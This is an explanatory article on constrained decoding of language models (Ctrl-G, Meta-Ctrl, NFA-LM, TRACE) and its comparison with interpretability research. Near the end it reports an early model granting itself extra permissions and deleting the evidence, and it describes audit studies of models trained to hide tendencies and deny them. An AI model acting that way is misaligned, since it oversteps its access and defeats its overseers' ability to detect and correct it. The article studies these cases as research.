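GPT-4 wrote better continuations but often did not follow the instructions. It did worse on insertions, where the new text must lead into an existing passage. Ctrl-G treats that passage as part of the constraint, so the lookahead steers the text toward it from the first word.

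OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so the comparison with it is little evidence of how well the models of late 2026 follow such instructions. The test was also lenient on Ctrl-G, because the researchers generated 128 drafts per task from each model and kept the most probable one without checking whether it met the constraints. Using a short program to discard the drafts that failed would probably have raised GPT-4's score considerably. Nevertheless, in *Weighted Model Counting Problems in the Context of LLMs*, Van den Broeck (2026) still told an audience in February that Ctrl-G "wipes the floor with GPT4". Ctrl-G's 100 percent score for meeting the constraints remains informative because it follows from a proof.

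In a smaller trial on school mathematics, TULU2 failed to use all the numbers in the question on 293 of 1,319 test problems. In one of Van den Broeck's examples, the task is to find the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60 percent of that. TULU2 alone answered $24. When Ctrl-G forced it to mention every number in its working, it reached the right answer, $64. Ctrl-G raised accuracy across the 293 problems by 3.4 points to 28.3 percent, counting the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The constraint held every time, but the answer was still wrong on more than 70 percent of the problems because using all the numbers is only loosely related to solving the problem.

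### Planning for robots

The group's newest system applies the method to household robots, where it is easier to write down much of what makes an answer correct. In *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, August 2026), whose eight authors include Van den Broeck, a language model writes a plan as a list of actions. A plan can fail because its format is wrong or because an action is impossible, such as putting a plate into a closed dishwasher.

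A single DFA that enforced the format and tracked the objects in the room would need a separate state for every combination of a position in the text and a situation in the room. For a typical task, that meant 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory. Meta-Ctrl instead uses one automaton that reads tokens and enforces the format, and another that reads whole actions, such as "open the dishwasher", and tracks which objects are open, held or switched on. Together they have about 57,000 states and need 1.6 gigabytes. Yidou-Weng and colleagues showed that the two automata give the same result as the single DFA as long as each list of actions can be written in exactly one way.

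They tested Meta-Ctrl on two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. The table shows the percentage of action plans that ran to the end and the percentage that achieved their goal.

| | Llama 3 alone | With Meta-Ctrl |
|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome: plan ran | 23.6 | 97.7 |
| VirtualHome: goal achieved | 21.3 | 90.4 |
| BEHAVIOR: plan ran | 16 | 89 |
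| BEHAVIOR: goal achieved | 10 | 34 |

On VirtualHome, Meta-Ctrl beat every model on the benchmark's leaderboard, the best of which scored 78.4. But those models date from 2024, and the *EAI Report* describes a 2025 competition on the same benchmark. On BEHAVIOR, OpenAI's o1-preview, also from 2024, achieved 81 percent of the goals, far more than Meta-Ctrl. Yidou-Weng and colleagues attribute the gap to the simulators' task descriptions. VirtualHome's contain 82 percent of the conditions that the actions depend on, but BEHAVIOR's contain only 24 percent, so the researchers had to supply the rest from a public database and some general rules.

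They also tested parts of the system separately to see which mattered. On VirtualHome, a plain search through the automaton with no language model achieved 83.8 percent of the goals, more than any model on the leaderboard. A language model with masking achieved 81.7 percent, and one with full lookahead achieved about 90 percent, whether the HMM was trained or not. Most of the improvement over Llama 3 alone therefore came from the rules people had encoded. The language model and the lookahead added about seven points, mainly by choosing sensible objects and a sensible order.

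In a trial with a real robot arm, all 60 of Meta-Ctrl's plans were valid, compared with 3 of 60 from Llama 3 alone. The arm completed 51 of the 60 tasks with Meta-Ctrl's plans and failed on the other nine because of perception errors or dropped objects.

Meta-Ctrl may be the robotics project that Van den Broeck mentioned to Polgreen in April. He described a model with 7 billion parameters whose accuracy had doubled, but Meta-Ctrl uses models with 8 billion or more, and in the tests above it more than tripled the share of goals that Llama 3 achieved. Some of its other results are closer to a doubling, such as a rise from 48.8 to 89.9 percent on a related VirtualHome task. He could have been rounding or describing an earlier version.

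### Why Van den Broeck bets on circuits

An HMM is a simple kind of probabilistic circuit. A DFA can take the same form, so the lookahead can be computed by multiplying the two circuits and adding up the result. Van den Broeck hopes that larger and more flexible circuits will imitate language models better than HMMs do. He doubts that an entirely different kind of model would do better still, because of the theorem he proved with Broadrick and colleagues in *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (2025).

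The theorem shows that small circuits exist wherever a fast algorithm can compute both ordinary marginals and a more demanding kind, marginals with "virtual evidence". An ordinary marginal fixes some variables and sums over the rest, which is equivalent to multiplying every excluded outcome by zero. Virtual evidence also allows other weights, such as 0.3 for an outcome that now seems less likely.

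The proof also assumes a "real RAM", an idealized computer that stores any real number exactly and does each arithmetic operation in a single step. A program on such a machine only adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and compares numbers. The comparisons decide which branch runs next. The researchers show that at least one branch must compute the right formula for all inputs, and they can then turn the arithmetic along that branch into a circuit.

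Van den Broeck noted in his February slides that it is an open problem whether the theorem holds for real computers, which store numbers with finitely many digits. For ordinary marginals, the corresponding claim is false under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Broadrick and colleagues constructed a function from conditions on whether certain sums are odd or even. A computer can find the function's marginals quickly by solving linear equations, but no small circuit of the kind they studied can represent the function. They concluded that more expressive tractable models may exist.

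## What the guarantee leaves open, and what interpretability offers instead

Ctrl-G can only guarantee a constraint that someone has written as a DFA small enough to compute with. Some requirements take one sentence to state but need an enormous DFA. For example, suppose the tenth token from the end of a text must be a keyword from a list. A DFA reads from left to right with no information about where the text will end, so its state has to record which of the last ten tokens were keywords. That takes 2^10, or 1,024, states, and the same requirement for the thirtieth token from the end takes more than a billion.

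A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) can express the ten-token version with 11 states. An NFA can have several possible next states for the same token, and it accepts a text if at least one path through its states ends in an accepting state. This one starts a new path at every keyword, counts nine more tokens, and accepts the text if one of these paths finishes counting on the last token.

The smaller machine makes the lookahead harder to compute. A text can have several accepting paths, so a sum over paths can count it more than once. Computer scientists know of no fast way to count exactly how many texts of a given length an NFA accepts, and they have strong reasons to think none exists.

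### A test on 500 hard constraints

There is a fast approximation, which Sun and Meel (2026) adapted to language models in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*. Their system, NFA-LM, uses an HMM as Ctrl-G does, but it estimates the lookahead from random samples and counts each text along only one of its paths. They proved that, at the settings they used, there is at least a 90 percent chance that all the estimates for a given text are within 10 percent of the HMM's exact values.

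Sun and Meel, of the University of Toronto, tested NFA-LM on 500 constraints from ten families that are difficult for DFAs. One family requires at least one keyword from a list to occur exactly once. A DFA must track whether each keyword has occurred never, once or more often, which for 20 keywords means about 3.5 billion combinations. Each text could have up to 64 tokens, and each system had 256 seconds to write it. The table gives the results for Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model from Google, and for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that worked without a constraint tool. Luna also graded the texts for quality from 1 to 4, and these scores cover only texts that met their constraint.

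| | Constraint met | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna alone | 61.2% | 1.9 s | 2.93 |
| Gemma alone | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Gemma with masking | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Gemma with Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| Gemma with NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

With a second open model, Qwen3.5-2B, Ctrl-G finished 45.2 percent of the tasks. It ran out of time or memory on the others, mostly those with larger constraints. This counts against Van den Broeck's claim to have made exact reasoning tractable. Ctrl-G's calculation is fast relative to the size of the DFA, but the DFA can be exponentially larger than the requirement it expresses.

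The same test supports his case against the alternatives. A commercial model from 2026 missed almost two in five constraints, and masking met them all but produced poor writing. In one task, the word "uses" had to appear on both sides of the word "and". With masking, the model wrote a normal sentence about an actress curling her hair, repeated "end" 46 times, and added "and uses" just before it ran out of tokens. With NFA-LM, it wrote one natural sentence that contained "uses" twice. NFA-LM generalizes Ctrl-G, so its success is also evidence for looking ahead with an HMM.

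Ctrl-G's slightly higher quality score is misleading because it covers only the tasks that Ctrl-G finished. This easier mix of tasks is a more likely explanation for the difference than Ctrl-G's exact calculation, which is the explanation Sun and Meel give. In the 232 cases where they could compute the exact values for Gemma, NFA-LM's largest error was about 0.3 percent. They also didn't test generate-and-check, although Luna could have written about 15 drafts in the time NFA-LM took for one text.

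Van den Broeck's group was no longer limited to DFAs by then. The system that Dang and colleagues published in June 2026 accepts NFAs, but Sun and Meel did not test it. For a grammar of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, Dang and colleagues needed an NFA with about 32,000 states. When they tried to build the equivalent DFA, the computer ran out of memory.

Nested structures, such as brackets within brackets, cause a similar problem because a finite automaton needs separate states for each combination of open brackets. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) instead uses an automaton with a stack, a list that stores the brackets still to be closed. The paper shows how to compute the HMM's lookahead in polynomial time for many programming and data languages. A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use.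 For a broader class of grammars, Sun and Meel cite an approximation whose running time grows with the 57th power of the text's length.

### How far the guidance can stray

An inaccurate HMM can't make Ctrl-G break a constraint, but it can distort the language model's preferences among the texts that satisfy the constraint. No theorem limits how far the HMM's predictions can be from the language model's. Sun and Meel acknowledge the same limitation in NFA-LM, whose error bound compares its estimates only with the HMM.

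Suppose, for example, that a text must end with a certain word, and the language model can open with A (probability 0.9) or B (probability 0.1). It would then reach the required word 1 percent of the time after A and 50 percent of the time after B. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.009 for A and 0.05 for B, so B should open about 85 percent of the texts that satisfy the constraint. If the HMM wrongly estimates the chances of reaching the word as 2 percent after A and 20 percent after B, the products become 0.018 and 0.020, and B's share drops to about 53 percent, although every text still ends with the required word.

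Dang and colleagues correct this bias with sequential Monte Carlo, a method of weighted sampling. The computer writes several drafts in parallel. After each token, it weights each draft by comparing the probability it used to choose that token with the probability the draft should have had. It then draws a new set of drafts in proportion to the weights, copying some drafts and dropping others. In the example, each finished draft that begins with B would get five times the weight of one that begins with A, which restores B's share to 85 percent.

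As the number of drafts grows, the results converge to the language model's own distribution over acceptable texts, even if the HMM is poor, though a better HMM requires fewer drafts. But this convergence doesn't bound the error with the 4 or 16 drafts a user might run. When Dang and colleagues had a model write database queries for 500 questions, the HMM version with a single draft was right 56.2 percent of the time, compared with 59.8 percent for ordinary masking. With eight drafts, the HMM version scored 69.1 percent and ordinary masking scored 67.2 percent. The stricter mask alone scored 69.0 percent, so the HMM added almost nothing.

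A more accurate lookahead would also reduce the bias. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), including Van den Broeck, found that an HMM made nearly the same predictions after "they fired the coach" as after "they fired the employee". Setting the HMM's hidden state from the language model's internal representation of the text lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 10 to 15 percent.

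### Requirements that have no automaton

No advance in automata will produce a DFA that recognizes true statements, because a DFA reads only the text and truth depends on the world. Harm often depends on who is reading the text and what they intend to do. Honesty depends on whether a statement matches what the model represents as true, so the same sentence can be honest from one model and dishonest from another.

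*TRACE Back from the Future* describes TRACE, a system from Van den Broeck's group that handles "soft" properties such as toxicity by replacing the DFA with a learned classifier. The classifier gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed weight between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that a text is non-toxic by multiplying the weights of its tokens.

This simple form lets TRACE use almost the same backward calculation as Ctrl-G. Let E(t, z) be the expected product of the weights of all tokens after position t if the HMM is in hidden state z. At the end of the text E is 1, and for every earlier position:

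E(t, z) = Σ over z′ of p(z′ | z) × Σ over x of p(x | z′) × w(x) × E(t + 1, z′)

Suppose insults have a weight of 0.2 and all other words a weight of 1. In a "calm" hidden state, the HMM produces an insult 1 percent of the time, and in a "hostile" state, 10 percent. If the state doesn't change for the next 20 tokens, the expected product of their weights is 0.992²⁰, or about 0.85, in the calm state and 0.92²⁰, or about 0.19, in the hostile one. TRACE therefore lowers the probability of a harmless word if that word makes the hostile state more likely.

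The researchers tested TRACE on GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, with 10,000 prompts that can lead to toxic text. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations and scored them with Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier. They compared TRACE with DPO, which trains the language model itself on pairs of better and worse answers. In the table, a continuation counts as toxic if it scored above 0.5, and diversity measures how rarely word pairs repeat.

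| | Average of each prompt's highest toxicity score | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.385 | 25.4% | 0.87 |
| With DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 0.76 |
| With TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 0.87 |
| With TRACE, stronger setting | 0.163 | 1.6% | 0.85 |

TRACE matched DPO without making the text more repetitive and added only about 10 percent to the time per token. Fitting a classifier for a new property takes seconds. On Gemma 2B, a somewhat newer small model, TRACE reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 23 to 2 percent.

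Even with the stronger setting, about 160 of the 10,000 prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. TRACE computes its lookahead exactly, but the classifier's weights were fitted to another toxicity scorer's judgments, so the decision about what counts as safe is still statistical. The weights also ignore context. An insult gets the same penalty in a threat as in a sentence condemning the insult, and a threat made of ordinary words may get none. The researchers confirmed that their classifier reproduces toxicity scores less accurately than a neural network, but they accepted this because a neural classifier would have to process every possible continuation in full.

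### The case for looking inside

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model computes, and why, from its internal activity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for this work in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, so nobody can say in detail why a model makes a particular choice. Training might give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Good behavior in tests is poor evidence against this, he argues, because a deceptive model would behave well during the test, much as a terrorist would deny being one if asked.

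Amodei wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models, a checkup that would probably find a wide range of problems, including ones that never show in a model's answers. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was optimistic partly because of the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

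Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view but rejected it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He agreed that outward behavior is unreliable evidence, but argued that Amodei's side was holding behavioral tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. The tools introduce errors, and models store many concepts in overlapping form. It is also very hard to show that a model isn't deceptive, because researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 90 percent of a model, or even 99.99 percent, would be enough. Nanda still wanted interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several, since its mistakes may differ from those of other methods.

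Estimates of how much researchers understand about neural networks vary widely. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes a debate that began when Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that these networks may be much easier to interpret than his colleagues had assumed. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

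Both companies' teams have since lowered their ambitions. In December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that Nanda's team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and would work on tasks it could test on current models. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. It also gave a new reason for urgency: the latest models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If this continues, people who read only a model's outputs and chain of thought will catch fewer problems.

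### What the tools could do in 2026

One of the newer tools is the natural language autoencoder, which has two parts. The first turns a model's internal activity at one token into a plain English description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Developers train both parts together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

The tool has helped find a fault that nobody was looking for. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

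Another case is closer to Amodei's concern. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Deleting files is routine, so checking the commands alone could not have distinguished concealment from ordinary cleanup.

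But such descriptions can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), researchers reversed individual claims in one autoencoder's descriptions to test whether the reconstruction depended on them. They could show this dependence for only about 2 percent of the specific claims. In a related test in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring model always ranked the true account of a model's activity above accounts of other activity. But it ranked the true account above a copy with one to four false claims inserted only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Training rewards descriptions that identify the right activity, and a description can do that even if some of its details are false.

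In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of whether interpretability tools help to predict behavior. They collected thousands of odd behaviors that no one had planted and found changes to the prompt that removed them. For example, the open model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

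They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change, and asked whether the change would affect the behavior. Access to any of three tools, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. The natural language autoencoder's output often included both the cause and the behavior, but it described one as leading to the other in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the change had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues did not let Claude use the tools to alter the model's internal activity, which might have been more informative.

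The tools do better at finding behaviors that researchers have planted. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden tendency and deny it, then had an AI agent investigate them. The agent identified about 37 percent of the tendencies through ordinary conversation. The best tools raised this to more than 50 percent by sending the model a wide variety of prompts, without examining its internal activity. Interpretability tools were less effective overall, with some exceptions. In one group of models, a tool that answers questions about internal activity raised the detection of hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88 percent.

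### Proofs about outputs and evidence about causes

Van den Broeck does not compare his approach with interpretability in the talks, slides and interview discussed here, so the comparison below is not his.

| | Exact constraints | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| What is checked | The text a model writes | The computation that produces it |
| Strength of assurance | Proof covering every finished output | Evidence that may be incomplete or wrong |
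| Coverage | Properties that someone has stated exactly | Potentially also problems that no one foresaw |
| Typical failure | No text in time, or a useless text that meets the rule | A missed problem or a false alarm |

TRACE falls between the two columns, since it acts on the text but offers only statistical evidence that the result is safe.

A proof about outputs holds whatever the model's aims are. If a DFA restricts an agent to five commands, even a deceptive model can't issue a sixth. But the proof doesn't cover harm the agent could do with those five, so evidence about its aims would still be useful. Such evidence can justify an investigation, but the 2026 results are too weak to justify certifying a model as safe when interpretability tools find nothing.

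The Russian answers show how the two approaches could work together. Once Anthropic's researchers knew of the fault, a one-state automaton that rejects Cyrillic letters could have guaranteed that no such answer reached an English-speaking user. But nobody would have thought to write that rule beforehand, and it would not have led anyone to the faulty training data.
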